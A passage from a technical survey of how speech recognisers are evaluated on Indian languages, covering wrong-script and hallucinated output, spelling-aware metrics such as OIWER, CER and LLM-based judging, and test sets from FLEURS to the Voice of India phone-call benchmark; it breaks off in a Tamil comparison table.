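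The rate of wrong-script output also depends on segment length. In the five languages other than Urdu, it falls as segments get longer, perhaps because a very short clip doesn't contain enough speech to identify the language. In four of them, the rate is between 4.6% and 8.5% for segments under three seconds and at most 0.5% for those over fourteen seconds. Telugu's rate also falls, but from a much lower level. In Urdu, the rate rises from 0.86% for segments under three seconds to 18.64% for those over fourteen. Josh Talks concludes that Scribe v2 systematically confuses Urdu with Hindi. It is unclear why longer clips make this worse. Most everyday words belong to both languages, so if the system was trained on far more Hindi, each extra word might raise the probability it assigns to Hindi.

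On the same segments, Google's Gemini 3 Pro never used the wrong script, and Saaras v3, from the Indian company Sarvam, did so in 0.3% of cases, so the recordings themselves don't explain the wrong-script errors.

Other systems have the problem much more severely. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on 20 Urdu clips each. Systems from Qwen and Meta, and version 3.5 of AssemblyAI's system, wrote most of the clips in Devanagari, and their WER was 50% or more on 85 to 95% of the clips. Meta's and AssemblyAI's systems had no Urdu setting, but Qwen's wrote Devanagari even with Urdu selected. Zoom's system wrote 19 clips in Latin letters. AssemblyAI's version 3.6 and ElevenLabs' system used the correct script. That doesn't contradict the Josh Talks result, because a fault that affects 7% of segments would appear only once or twice in 20 clips.

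Users have also reported to OpenAI that Whisper wrote Hindi speech in the Arabic or Persian script used for Urdu, according to *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*.

How often a system identifies the wrong language is seldom published, but the model card for Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-flex*, a recogniser for 27 Indian languages, gives some figures. It identifies Malayalam and Tamil correctly 98% of the time, and Kannada and Bengali 96%. For languages with close relatives, the figures are far lower:

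- Urdu: 49%
- Maithili: 36%
- Hindi: 26%
- Bhojpuri: 5%

A random guess among 27 languages would be right 4% of the time, so for Bhojpuri the model does barely better than chance. When the model mistakes Bhojpuri for Hindi, the transcript is still in Devanagari, though possibly with Hindi words. When it mistakes Urdu for Hindi, the transcript is also in Devanagari, which someone who reads only Perso-Arabic script can't read. Bodhan AI advises users to set the language themselves if they know it.

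However, setting the language doesn't always produce the correct script, especially if the model had little training data in that language. In *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, Rahman (2026) ran seven sizes of Whisper on FLEURS recordings with the correct language set and measured the share of output characters in the correct script. The results for Indian languages closely follow the number of training hours. Urdu and Tamil, with over 100 hours each, came out in the correct script from every model. Hindi, with 12 hours, failed only in the two smallest models, which mostly wrote it in Latin letters. Bengali, with 1.3 hours, failed in every model up to large-v2. Malayalam, with half an hour, failed in all seven, and even large-v3 wrote 90% of the clips mainly in Devanagari.

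In Rahman's test, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 113% on Bengali and wrote 92% of the clips mainly in Devanagari. Writing in the wrong script probably also explains at least part of the 104.1% that Radford and colleagues measured earlier for the same model on Bengali in FLEURS. When the output is in the wrong script, WER doesn't measure how many Bengali words the model recognised.

Two other models in the study, Meta's MMS and SeamlessM4T, almost always used the correct script. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that takes written instructions, wrote Urdu mostly in Devanagari when instructed to transcribe the speech in its original language. When the instruction named the language and the script, the share of characters in the correct script rose from 6.5% to 97.0%, and WER fell by 75.3 points.

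Whisper's choice of script is also partly separate from its recognition of words. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) compared the decoder's internal values when it wrote in one script and in another. Adding the difference to those values during transcription made Whisper switch scripts. A model can therefore recognize the words and need only a small adjustment to write them in a different script, as in the Urdu case.

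### Translating instead of transcribing

After the language label, Whisper's decoder receives a marker for the task, either transcription or translation into English. In training, 99.8% of the hours of Hindi audio came with the translation marker and English text, as did all of the Assamese, Sindhi and Sanskrit audio. Whisper therefore learned to produce only English text from Assamese speech, and it may translate the speech even when a user asks for a transcription. Radford and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

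Whisper's translation scores show that it can extract meaning from speech that it can't transcribe. The scores use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Large-v2 scored 16.2 when translating Gujarati into English, although its WER for transcribing Gujarati was 102.7%. This fits the training data, which had almost 700 times as many hours of translated Gujarati speech as transcribed Gujarati speech. Tamil had a much better WER of 17.5% but a BLEU score of only 9.2. For comparison, German scored 34.6.

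Whisper can also translate between languages other than English. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings that contain two languages. Whisper assigned one language label to the whole recording and usually translated speech in the other language into the labelled one. When the researchers altered the encoder's output to favour the other language, both the label and the language of the transcript changed.

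Scribe v2 sometimes does this to a single word. In 403 segments, or 0.14% of the benchmark, Josh Talks found that it had written English words in Indian speech as Russian, Chinese, Korean, Japanese or Thai. In one Hindi clip, it replaced the second half of "provide" with the Chinese word for "provide". In another, it replaced "hygiene" with the Korean word for "environment". The two words sound nothing alike, so mishearing alone doesn't explain the error.

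### Invented and runaway output

A hallucination is text with no basis in the audio. When the encoder's output contains little useful information, the decoder tends to produce phrases that were common in training. In Rahman's study, some small Whisper models transcribed Georgian sentences as "Welcome to my channel", a typical opening of an internet video.

The two-second clip of the name Amitabh Bachchan shows different degrees of this. Six of the twelve systems that Josh Talks lists got it right. GPT-4o Transcribe came close with अमिता बचन (*Amitā Bachan*). Whisper wrote "I m not a cent" and xAI's Grok wrote "I am David Chen", English sentences that roughly fit the rhythm and some of the sounds. Meta's Omnilingual ASR wrote a Hindi sentence, अम्म इधर आप अच्छे हैं ("um, you are good here"). Of these four versions, only GPT-4o's would let a reader guess the actor's name.

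Error rates can exceed 100% only when the output contains extra words, and rates this high can help to distinguish types of failure. AssemblyAI's Universal model scored 104.8% in Assamese and 103.8% in Bengali on the Voice of India benchmark. *Voice of India* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, treats these scores as a sign of transcription failure. Scores this close to 100% can result from few extra words if the model writes about as many words as the speaker said and gets nearly all of them wrong, as happens with wrong-script output.

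GPT-4o Mini Transcribe, which scored close to 300% in Gujarati, also scored 158.8% in Malayalam in the August 2026 results. The Gujarati figure means that the model inserted at least 195 extra words for every 100 in the reference. One common cause of such long output is a loop, in which the decoder keeps repeating a word or phrase. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes more likely, because the decoder bases each new piece on the text so far. Josh Talks doesn't say what the extra Gujarati words were. Rahman documents a clear case of looping in Somali, where the smallest Whisper model scored 458% while using the correct script.

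Whisper's developers added a check for loops. Repetitive text compresses well, so if a standard compression program shrinks a segment's transcript by a factor of more than 2.4, the software transcribes the segment again, choosing pieces of text more randomly. It also does this if the average probability of the pieces is too low. Radford and colleagues found that such measures helped but did not remove the problem.

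Single invented words are harder to notice. Josh Talks counted a substituted word as unsupported if it matched no accepted word in the reference, appeared in no other system's transcript of the clip and sounded unlike everything in the reference. Averaged over thirteen languages, 9.9% of Scribe v2's substitutions were unsupported, compared with 6.3% of Saaras v3's. Most of these unsupported words were ordinary words of the language, so a spelling checker would not flag them and a reader without the recording would have no reason to suspect them.

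## Counting errors when a word has several correct spellings

Plain word error rate (WER) counts only one spelling of each word as correct, so an accurate transcript in an Indian language can score poorly. Some of the software that cleans up text before scoring also deletes vowels from Indian-language words, which can make a poor transcript score too well.

### Accurate transcripts with poor scores

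If the reference is वह doctor के पास गया ("he went to the doctor") and the recogniser writes डॉक्टर for "doctor", one of the five words doesn't match, so the WER is 20% even though the transcript has no real error.

Other kinds of variation cause the same problem. The table's two Hindi examples come from Josh Talks, the Tamil one from Sarvam AI's *Evaluating Indian Language ASR* and the Kannada one from *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024).

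| Variation | Reference | Output | Meaning | Words counted wrong | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional dot | उसने ज़रूर खाना खाया | उसने जरूर खाना खाया | "He certainly ate" | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Number in words or digits | कुल पांच सौ छात्र उपस्थित थे | कुल 500 छात्र उपस्थित थे | "In all, 500 students were present" | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| Formal or colloquial | அவர்கள் ஒன்றாக வேலை செய்கிறார்கள் | அவுங்க ஒண்ணா வேலை செய்றாங்க | "They work together" | 3 of 4 | 75% |
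| Separate or merged words | ಅವರು ಎಲ್ಲಿ ಇದ್ದಾರೆ | ಅವರು ಎಲ್ಲಿದ್ದಾರೆ | "Where are they?" | 2 of 3 | 66.7% |

The dot in the first example is a nukta. It turns the letter for *j* into one for *z*, a sound that came into Hindi with Persian and Arabic words, and many writers leave the dot out. A computer can also store the dotted letter either as one character or as the plain letter followed by a dot. The two look identical on screen but don't match as text unless the scoring software first converts them to the same form.

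Sandhi is the merging of sounds where two words meet. In Kannada, for example, *elli* ("where") and *iddāre* ("are") become *elliddāre*. Speakers don't pronounce the spaces between words, so the audio may not show whether the transcriber wrote one word or two. Sandhi is especially troublesome in the long words of Dravidian languages such as Malayalam and Kannada.

Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, measured how far two acceptable transcripts can differ. They ran a recogniser on IndicVoices test recordings in 22 languages, asked experienced transcribers to correct its output, and compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts. The two versions differed by an average of 20.4% WER, although people had approved both. Some of the difference came from human mistakes and unclear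 audio, but much of it was legitimate spelling variation.

### A normaliser that deletes vowels

The usual remedy is a normaliser, a program that removes unimportant differences from both texts before the comparison. An English normaliser might delete punctuation and turn "don't" into "do not". Indian languages need their own rules. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a normaliser for Hindi, Telugu and Odia. It handles optional dots, two ways of marking a nasal vowel, and numbers written as words or digits. No native speaker has yet reviewed its number tables for Telugu and Odia, so its developers warn against comparing their error rates in those languages with outside figures.

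Whisper's developers wrote detailed text normalisation rules for English but only a simple normaliser for other languages. The simple normaliser replaces every character that the Unicode standard classes as a "mark" with a space. In European languages, marks are mostly accents, and the normaliser first combines each accent with its letter, so the Finnish *ä* survives. The vowel signs of Indian scripts are also marks, but they have no combined form with their consonants, so the normaliser replaces them with spaces and splits the word.

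This makes दिन (*din*, "day") and दान (*dān*, "donation") identical, since both become द न. It also lowers the WER of the earlier example, where "cat" replaced "Delhi", from 33.3% to 18.2%. The reference becomes म झ कल स बह द ल ल ज न ह, which counts as eleven words instead of six, while the output still has two errors.

Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, measured the effect on FLEURS, the public test set of read sentences. They scored the small Whisper model, and versions of it that other developers had fine-tuned on each language, with and without the normaliser.

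| Language | Original model's WER without the normaliser | Cut from the normaliser (points) | Cut for the fine-tuned model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Some of this improvement is legitimate. English WER also fell, by about 5 points, because the normaliser removed differences in punctuation and capital letters. Some of the Hindi reduction probably has the same harmless cause, but punctuation can hardly explain the reductions for Tamil and Malayalam.

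The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to Manohar and colleagues, Meta used this normaliser to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, AssemblyAI used it for Conformer-1, and Hugging Face included it in a popular software library. Published error rates for Indian languages may be too low if the evaluator used this normaliser.

Radford and colleagues warned that their normaliser might be too closely fitted to Whisper's output. They compared it with an independent normaliser and found similar results on most datasets, but on three English datasets theirs reduced Whisper's errors significantly more. The differences they discuss involve contractions and numbers, not vowel signs.

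### How OIWER works

Orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER) does not change the vowels and gives each reference word a list of accepted forms. Together, the lists are called a lattice. Bhogale and colleagues calculate the score in three steps.

1. **List the accepted forms.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that takes written instructions, received the whole transcript and proposed alternatives for each word or phrase. Its instructions covered vowel signs, loanwords, compound words, regional pronunciation, joined letters, sandhi and numbers. Native speakers then added missing forms and deleted wrong ones.
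2. **Find the closest path.** A program chooses one form from each list so that the resulting sentence needs the fewest corrections to match the recogniser's output.
3. **Count what remains.** The program divides the remaining substitutions, deletions and insertions by the number of reference words.

The program doesn't have to write out every possible sentence. Let *V*ᵢ be the list for position *i* in the reference, and let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the fewest errors when the first *i* positions are matched with the first *j* words of output. Then

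*D*(*i*, *j*) = min [ *D*(*i* − 1, *k*) + *d*(*v*, output words *k* + 1 to *j*) ]

The minimum is over every form *v* in *V*ᵢ and every *k* from 0 to *j*. The function *d* is the ordinary count of word errors, and *D*(0, *j*) = *j* because output words with no matching reference are all insertions. A form can contain several words, which lets the program match "passbook" with "pass book".

In the doctor example, the second list contains both "doctor" and डॉक्टर. The program chooses whichever one the recogniser wrote, so the OIWER is 0%. If the recogniser had written the Hindi word for "director", neither form would match and the OIWER would be 20%.

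For the clip in which someone says "Amitabh Bachchan", Josh Talks lists six forms of the first name and eight of the second, in Devanagari and Latin letters. Any of the 48 combinations gets a word error rate of 0%, while Whisper's "I m not a cent" still gets 250%. The lists are somewhat arbitrary. They accept "Bachan" in Latin letters but not बचन, the same shortened spelling in Devanagari, so GPT-4o Transcribe's अमिता बचन has two errors out of two.

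Some lists accept different grammatical forms as well as different spellings. A Hindi example in Josh Talks' August 2026 report accepts है ("is") in place of हैं ("are"), and the feminine हमारी ("our") in place of हमारे. These pairs can be hard to tell apart in quick speech, and a listener would understand either form, but someone preparing subtitles would still have to correct the wrong one.

### What OIWER changes

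Bhogale and colleagues recruited 61 native-speaking transcribers for their version of the IndicVoices test. The lists of accepted spellings average 1.3 to 3.2 forms per word, depending on the language. Checking the lists took 1.2 minutes per recording, half as long as transcribing it again.

The researchers then scored several recognisers both ways. The table shows two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Nvidia's Canary that the researchers had fine-tuned on Indian speech.

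| Language | Canary, WER → OIWER | Gemini 2.5 Pro, WER → OIWER |
|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 11.7% → 8.1% | 19.1% → 12.8% |
| Hindi | 13.2% → 8.9% | 19.5% → 11.6% |
| Telugu | 22.9% → 13.7% | 33.4% → 19.4% |
| Tamil | 27.0% → 17.2% | 44.4% → 21.5% |
| Malayalam | 30.1% → 16.0% | 37.0% → 20.8% |

Scoring with OIWER, which accepts valid spelling variants, lowered Canary's average error rate by 6.3 points across the 22 languages and narrowed the average gap between Canary and Gemini from 18.1 points to 11.5. In Tamil, the gap shrank from 17.4 points to 4.3, so most of Gemini's apparent disadvantage there came from spelling. Nearly all the errors that disappeared were substitutions, as expected if the recognisers had written valid variants.

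To check whether OIWER matches human judgement, the researchers counted only the words that transcribers had changed when correcting Canary's output, and called the result the perceived WER. On average, plain WER was about 13 points above the perceived WER and OIWER was 6.9 points above it, so OIWER removed roughly half of the excess. The remaining gap was 1.5 points in Malayalam but much larger in Telugu and Konkani, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous audio.

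This evidence is limited for two reasons. People who correct a fluent transcript can overlook mistakes, which would make the perceived WER too low. Any more lenient metric would also move closer to the perceived WER, even if the errors it left out were real mistakes. A better test would compare OIWER with human readers' judgments of which individual transcripts are good.

OIWER came 4.9 points closer to the perceived WER than an older method from *Unsupervised Language agnostic WER Standardization* (2023), which finds interchangeable spellings and word divisions automatically. Language experts accepted about 99% of the pairs the older method found, but it missed many loanword spellings and colloquial forms in the IndicVoices test. Bhogale and colleagues had to replace the older method's private pronunciation software with a public program, which may have worsened its results.

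### Who chooses the accepted spellings?

Accounts of how the Voice of India lists came about differ. In April 2026, Josh Talks credited "native-speaking linguists" with building them before any scoring took place. In the August report, Mitesh Khapra of AI4Bharat said that the team had "manually curated" the variants. The benchmark paper, *Voice of India*, gives a larger role to software:

- Gemini 3 Flash proposed variants after receiving the reference transcript and the output of all the tested systems.
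- Gemini 3 Flash then reviewed the lists and removed invalid forms.
- If at least four of the eight best systems agreed on words missing from the lists, the developers flagged the passage. When the meaning differed enough, a person decided whether the audio was ambiguous and the words acceptable.
- If at least four systems transcribed a faint sound that the human transcript lacked, the developers made it optional.

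These accounts may be compatible. Josh Talks also says that native speakers approved, removed and added forms, so they may have been checking lists that Gemini drafted. But the paper mentions human review only for some of the passages where several systems agreed.

Accepting another spelling can't raise any system's error rate, but it lowers the rate only for systems that used that spelling. Gemini might therefore give Google's systems an advantage by listing the spellings that Gemini models tend to use. Showing Gemini every system's output should reduce that risk.

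The IndicVoices results allow a rough check of whether the lists favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both drafted them and was one of the models tested. Across all 22 languages, switching from WER to OIWER cut Gemini's average error rate by 34%, Canary's by 31% and that of AI4Bharat's IndicConformer by 29%. If Gemini had an advantage, it was small. Its error rate may also have fallen more because the other two models had learned spellings closer to those in the original transcripts.

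The rule about agreement between systems favours the output that most systems share. Systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees that four of them agree may be more willing to call the audio ambiguous.

The reference transcripts may be a larger source of bias than the lists. IndicConformer produced the first drafts in Assamese, Maithili, Odia and Urdu, and people then corrected them. People correcting a draft tend to keep any spelling they find acceptable, which may have helped IndicConformer's score. In the benchmark paper's results, it ranks first or second in those four languages, but between fourth and eighth in the other eleven. However, the developers may have chosen it for those four because it was already good at them, and it also had fewer competitors in three of them.

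One author of the original OIWER paper works at Sarvam AI, whose Sarvam Audio leads the benchmark. The spelling lists don't explain that lead, because Sarvam Audio also came first under plain WER in a comparison of six systems. The lists did change the order lower down, where Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro with a single reference transcript but fell behind it when the lists were applied.

A direct test would be to rebuild the lists with another company's language model and see whether the rankings changed. Outsiders can't do this for the whole benchmark, because Josh Talks keeps the main test set private to stop developers from training on it. But they can inspect a public sample and run the official scoring program, Voice of India's *voi_oiwer*, which always gives the same score for the same output and lists.

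Scores from different editions may not be comparable. IndicConformer's OIWER for Hindi was 8.2% in April 2026 and 6.5% in August. The August report covers somewhat fewer recordings, and the lists may have changed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the recogniser improved.

### Counting characters or converting scripts

Character error rate (CER) needs no lists of alternative spellings and handles merged words well. The Kannada example has a WER of 66.7% but a CER of 11.1%. Thennal and colleagues asked 20 people per language to rate transcripts from four recognisers. For Malayalam, CER's ranking agreed slightly better with the human ranking than WER's did, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.47.

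CER works badly when the transcript and the reference write a word in different scripts. In the doctor example, all six letters of "doctor" count as wrong in a sentence of sixteen characters, so the CER is 37.5%, almost double the WER. CER can also understate the work of correcting a transcript. Bhogale and colleagues point out that one wrong character may force a user to retype the whole word on an Indian-language keyboard.

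Another approach is to convert everything to one script before scoring. For a 2021 competition, *Multilingual and code-switching ASR challenges for low resource Indian languages* (2021) introduced a version of WER that accepts English words in either script. In *Code Switched and Code Mixed Speech Recognition for Indic languages* (2022), using this metric lowered one system's average measured error rate on Hindi-English and Bengali-English speech only from 26.47% to 25.32%. The review *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a related metric that compares pronunciations instead of spellings.

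Pattnayak (2026), in *SN-WER*, applied script conversion to transcripts of Indian speech that recognisers had written partly in Latin letters. Whisper's WER on Odia fell from 113% to 102%, so most of its errors had nothing to do with the script. Another test converted up to half the words in the output to Latin letters, which raised plain WER by 23.4 points and WER after script conversion by 15.8. Script conversion therefore removed about a third of the added errors. The paper reports a 67% reduction, but 67% is the share that remained. One likely reason so many remained is that English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation, so converting "doctor" letter by letter may not produce the usual डॉक्टर.

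Pattnayak recommends ignoring the script for uses such as search, but not for captions, which people have to read. OIWER accepts English words in either script but still counts Urdu written in Devanagari as wrong.

### Separating the kinds of error

*SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring program for dictation, where some types of error do more harm than others. A missing comma is quick to fix, but writing "Section 307" for "Section 302" in a court document is far more serious, because in the old Indian Penal Code Section 307 covered attempted murder and Section 302 covered murder.

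SCRIBE gives separate error rates for ordinary words, punctuation, numbers and specialist terms. To handle sandhi, where adjacent words merge, it can also match one word with two if the merged word begins like the first and ends like the second, with at most two characters of difference where they join. This doesn't require a list of accepted forms.

On read legal passages in Malayalam, the researchers' own recogniser had a plain WER of 44.52%. SCRIBE's total was 30.30%, made up as follows:

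- ordinary words: 15.96%
- punctuation: 12.12%
- specialist terms: 1.28%
- numbers: 0.94%

The researchers treat 15.96% as the true rate of recognition errors, but it isn't the share of words that were wrong, because SCRIBE divides every type of error by a total that includes punctuation marks. This makes the figure for words smaller. Sandhi explains only part of the fall from 44.52%. Some of it comes from SCRIBE counting punctuation separately from the words next to it.

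Language experts rated transcripts in three languages for the accuracy of words, numbers and punctuation. In Malayalam, SCRIBE's number score had a correlation of −0.92 with the experts' ratings, compared with −0.03 for plain WER. A negative correlation means that more errors went with lower ratings. SCRIBE's advantage was smaller for ordinary words in Malayalam, with a correlation of −0.36 compared with −0.18 for WER. In Kannada, SCRIBE did no better than WER on words.

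Manohar and colleagues object that OIWER is expensive and can't handle the misalignment that sandhi causes. The second objection is too strong because OIWER's lists can include merged and split forms, but it does hold when a valid form is missing.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also decide which differences between the recogniser's transcript and the reference count as errors. In Sarvam AI's version, called LLM-WER (LLM stands for "large language model"), a program aligns the two texts and finds the passages that differ. Gemini then checks whether each pair of passages has the same meaning or sounds alike, and the program removes the pairs Gemini accepts from the error count.

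A language model used to judge transcripts can mark a valid spelling as correct even if nobody listed it, but it can also miss real mistakes. दिल्ली ("Delhi") and बिल्ली ("cat") sound very similar, and a lenient model could accept one for the other. Sarvam AI instructs the model to reject doubtful pairs and recommends a separate score for names and numbers, where one wrong digit can send money to the wrong account.

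*LASER* (Parulekar and Jyothi, 2025) instead uses graded penalties, with none for a valid spelling, half a point for a small grammatical error and a full point for a change of meaning. Writing है for हैं counts as half an error, whereas OIWER may count it as correct. On 172 Hindi sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores correlated at 0.94 with human scores. The human scorers followed the same instructions as the model, so the correlation shows that Gemini can apply the rules but doesn't test whether the penalties reflect how much an error matters to users.

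The judge can be inconsistent. Parulekar and Jyothi found that language models sometimes treated the same ambiguity differently on different runs, especially in languages with less data. Sarvam AI advises evaluators to turn off randomness in the model's output, record the exact model version and rescore a fixed set of 50 samples whenever the judge changes. It recommends starting a new series of results if the scores change by more than one percentage point.

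## Test sets, from read sentences to telephone calls

OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences aloud in Tamil, and 64.2% on recordings of Tamil phone conversations.

### Sentences read aloud

FLEURS, the public set of read sentences in 102 languages, is still commonly used to test multilingual recognisers. In *State of the Art Speech Recognition with MAI-Transcribe-1* (2026), Microsoft AI called its new model the most accurate in the world across 25 languages and cited the model's FLEURS results.

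*FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022) takes its sentences from an existing machine-translation benchmark, so speakers of every language read the same content. It has about 12 hours of speech per language. Three paid native speakers recorded each sentence and paid evaluators checked the recordings, according to *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024). Some recordings failed the check, so the amount of speech varies between languages.

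FLEURS is good for finding languages that a system can hardly transcribe, such as Bengali for the early versions of Whisper. It can't show how a system copes with hesitation or code-mixing, because the speakers read from prepared text. It also can't show in which regions a system transcribes a language poorly, because it doesn't record the speakers' districts.

Kathbath is a larger Indian set of read speech. For *IndicSUPERB* (2022), Javed, Bhogale and colleagues recorded 1,218 people from 203 districts reading sentences of 8 to 15 words, mostly from news and government websites. Checkers rated each recording for accuracy, volume and background noise, and kept only those with full marks on all three, which at first meant rejecting nearly 60%. The team then asked people to practise each sentence, skip any with words they found difficult, and record at night, when there was less traffic and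 household noise. This produced clean training data but made the test recordings easier to recognise than everyday speech.

Unlike FLEURS, Kathbath has two test sets for each language, one with speakers who also appear in the training data and one with about 20 speakers who don't. Comparing results on the two shows how much the accuracy of a model trained on Kathbath depends on whether the speaker was in that data. Both sets also have noisy versions, made up of recordings that the checkers had rejected for milder faults.

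*Vistaar* combined existing sets into 59 tests in 12 languages. Of these tests, 12 come from Kathbath, 12 from Kathbath with added background noise, 11 from FLEURS, and the rest from four other datasets. All but one of the 59 use read speech, so a good average on Vistaar mostly reflects how well a system transcribes people reading.

The exception is Gramvaani, a set of Hindi phone recordings with many regional varieties. The table shows how two commercial systems did in 2023, according to *Vistaar*.

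| System (2023) | Kathbath, Hindi | Kathbath with added noise | Gramvaani phone speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.3% | 16.7% | 59.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 13.6% | 15.1% | 42.3% |

Playing background noise over read sentences raised the WER by only about two points, while the WER on real phone speech was three or four times as high as on read sentences. Adding noise to clean recordings is therefore a poor substitute for collecting calls. Part of the increase on phone speech may come from the reference transcripts, which Gramvaani crowdsourced and which vary in accuracy.

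Systems can rank differently even on two sets of read speech. The Vistaar team compared 14 systems on Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences, and IndicTTS, in which professional speakers read in a studio. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.26. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean that one ranking gave no information about the other.

### Unscripted speech and meetings

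The test portion of IndicVoices has about five hours in each of the 22 scheduled languages. The full collection is mostly unscripted and includes some phone recordings. Javed and colleagues kept a fifth of the speakers in every district out of the training data. To choose those speakers, they drew many random samples and picked the one with the best balance of age, gender, education and occupation.

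The number of test speakers ranges from 195 for Tamil to 14 for Gujarati, so one unusual voice could noticeably change a Gujarati score. The researchers also planned to enlarge the test as they reached new districts, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

Models trained on IndicVoices have an advantage on its test portion, because the same project chose the prompts, recorded the speech and set the transcription rules for both the training and test data. In 2024 AI4Bharat's own IndicASR, trained only on IndicVoices, scored 15.0% in Hindi, compared with 20.5% for Google's USM, and some of that gap probably comes from familiarity with this kind of data. Developers now use the test in publicity too. *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*, by Shivam, reports the company's claim that its Saaras v3 beat both models on IndicVoices.

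All these tests give the recogniser one speaker at a time. Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues (2026), in *Indic DiarBench*, test recordings with two to nine speakers, where a system must also work out who spoke when. This task is called diarization. The benchmark has about 108 hours in all 22 scheduled languages, from three sources:

- online meetings with a microphone close to each speaker (53 hours)
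- meetings with distant microphones, which pick up echo and noise (27 hours)
- YouTube conversations (28 hours)

Annotators wrote each transcript twice, once entirely in the language's own script and once with English words in Latin letters and numbers as digits. Either version counts as correct. The scoring joins all the words a system assigns to each speaker, then matches the system's speakers to the real ones in whichever way gives the fewest errors.

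Sarvam's system had the lowest error rate, 38.8%, followed by Amazon's with 43.7%. GPT-4o's was 83.1%. These rates are much higher than those from single-speaker tests, partly because a correctly recognised word counts as wrong if the system assigns it to the wrong person. Gemini 3 Pro, with an error rate of 58.9%, missed many short replies and gave unreliable times for when people spoke.

The benchmark has little data for the smaller languages. Twelve of the 22 languages appear only in online meetings, with 1.1 to 1.6 hours each, so the benchmark doesn't test how well a system handles a distant microphone in Santali or Kashmiri. The overall scores also cover different sets of languages, because not every system supports all 22.

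The table compares these sets with Voice of India, the benchmark of phone conversations.

| Test set | Year | Languages | Hours | Speakers | Type of speech | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 2022 | 102, including 13 Indian | 163 in the Indian languages, with training data | no total published | read | public |
| Kathbath | 2022 | 12 | 1,684, with training data | 1,218 | read | public |
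| Vistaar | 2023 | 12 | varies by test | varies by test | read, except one phone test | public |
| IndicVoices, test portion | 2024 | 22 | 109 | 1,936 | mostly unscripted | public |
| Voice of India | 2026 | 15 | 536 | 36,691 | unscripted phone conversations | private, with a public sample |
| Indic DiarBench | 2026 | 22 | about 108 | 485 in meetings, about 750 in videos | unscripted, several speakers | public |

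### Making Voice of India

*Voice of India* describes how the developers built the benchmark.

1. **Recruitment.** Josh Talks invited people from its own online community, which has millions of users across the country. Applicants had to pass a check of their familiarity with the language, and Josh Talks paid those who took part.
2. **Conversation.** Two people talked about an assigned everyday topic, such as travel or health care. Follow-up questions appeared gradually to keep them talking, but they had no script. The platform recorded each speaker on a separate channel.
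3. **Filtering.** Software cut the recordings at pauses and discarded very short or very long clips. It also removed clips that seemed to be in the wrong language, which left about 1,000 hours per language, and then those with poor sound.
4. **Regional quotas.** The developers grouped districts into 139 clusters by geography and dialect. Each cluster's share of the clips follows its share of the population in the 2011 census.
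5. **Rare words.** Within each quota, they gave priority to clips with unusual vocabulary.
6. **Transcription.** Recognisers drafted the transcripts, and a native speaker checked each one against the audio. Other annotators then checked it in six further rounds, and anything they flagged as inaccurate was transcribed again.
7. **Accepted spellings.** The developers listed the alternative spellings that OIWER accepts.

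The finished set has 306,230 clips averaging 6.3 seconds. It uses only about 4% of the speech left after the language check, so the selection rules matter a great deal.

The rule for rare words gives each word a weight according to how often it occurs in the recordings:

- up to 100 times: 50
- 101 to 300 times: 20
- 301 to 1,000 times: 5
- more than 1,000 times: 0.5

A clip's score is the average weight of its words. A clip of ten common words scores 0.5, but if one of them is rare, the score rises to (9 × 0.5 + 50) / 10 = 5.45. A clip with just two words, one common and one rare, scores 25.25. The rule therefore favours short clips that contain a rare word, and short clips are harder to transcribe. Amazon Transcribe's error rate was 18.7% on clips under two seconds and 10.5% on those over five. Systems would probably do better on a random sample of the same conversations, although the filter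 for poor sound makes the test easier by removing some of the hardest audio.

The regional quotas make the sample for each language more representative, but the hours recorded in each language are not proportional to its number of speakers. Hindi has 46.9 hours and Tamil 53.4, although the census counted more than seven times as many Hindi speakers as Tamil speakers. An error rate pooled over all the recordings is therefore not the one an average Indian would experience.

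The number of speakers also varies widely. Telugu has 7,833 speakers, averaging 24 seconds each, while Kannada has 320, averaging almost five minutes each. Hindi covers 306 districts with about nine minutes of speech per district, which is enough to show broad regional patterns but not to rank individual districts reliably.

It is unclear how closely the recordings resemble ordinary phone calls. Josh Talks says it recorded over a narrowband phone channel, but the paper describes an online platform that people used on smartphones, often with unstable internet connections. The conversations also differ from the calls many businesses need to transcribe, since people chatting about travel seldom read out account numbers or medicine names. Josh Talks plans separate tests for names, numbers, health care and finance.

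The benchmark leaves out nine of the 22 scheduled languages, including Nepali, Santali and Kashmiri. It also doesn't test Indian English, which has separate test sets such as Svarah.

### The same systems on two Tamil tests

Josh Talks compared six systems in Tamil on FLEURS and Voice of India. The FLEURS scores are plain WER, and the Voice of India scores are OIWER.

| System | FLEURS (WER) | Voice of India (OIWER) | Difference (points) |
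|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.4% | 15.7% | +4.3 |
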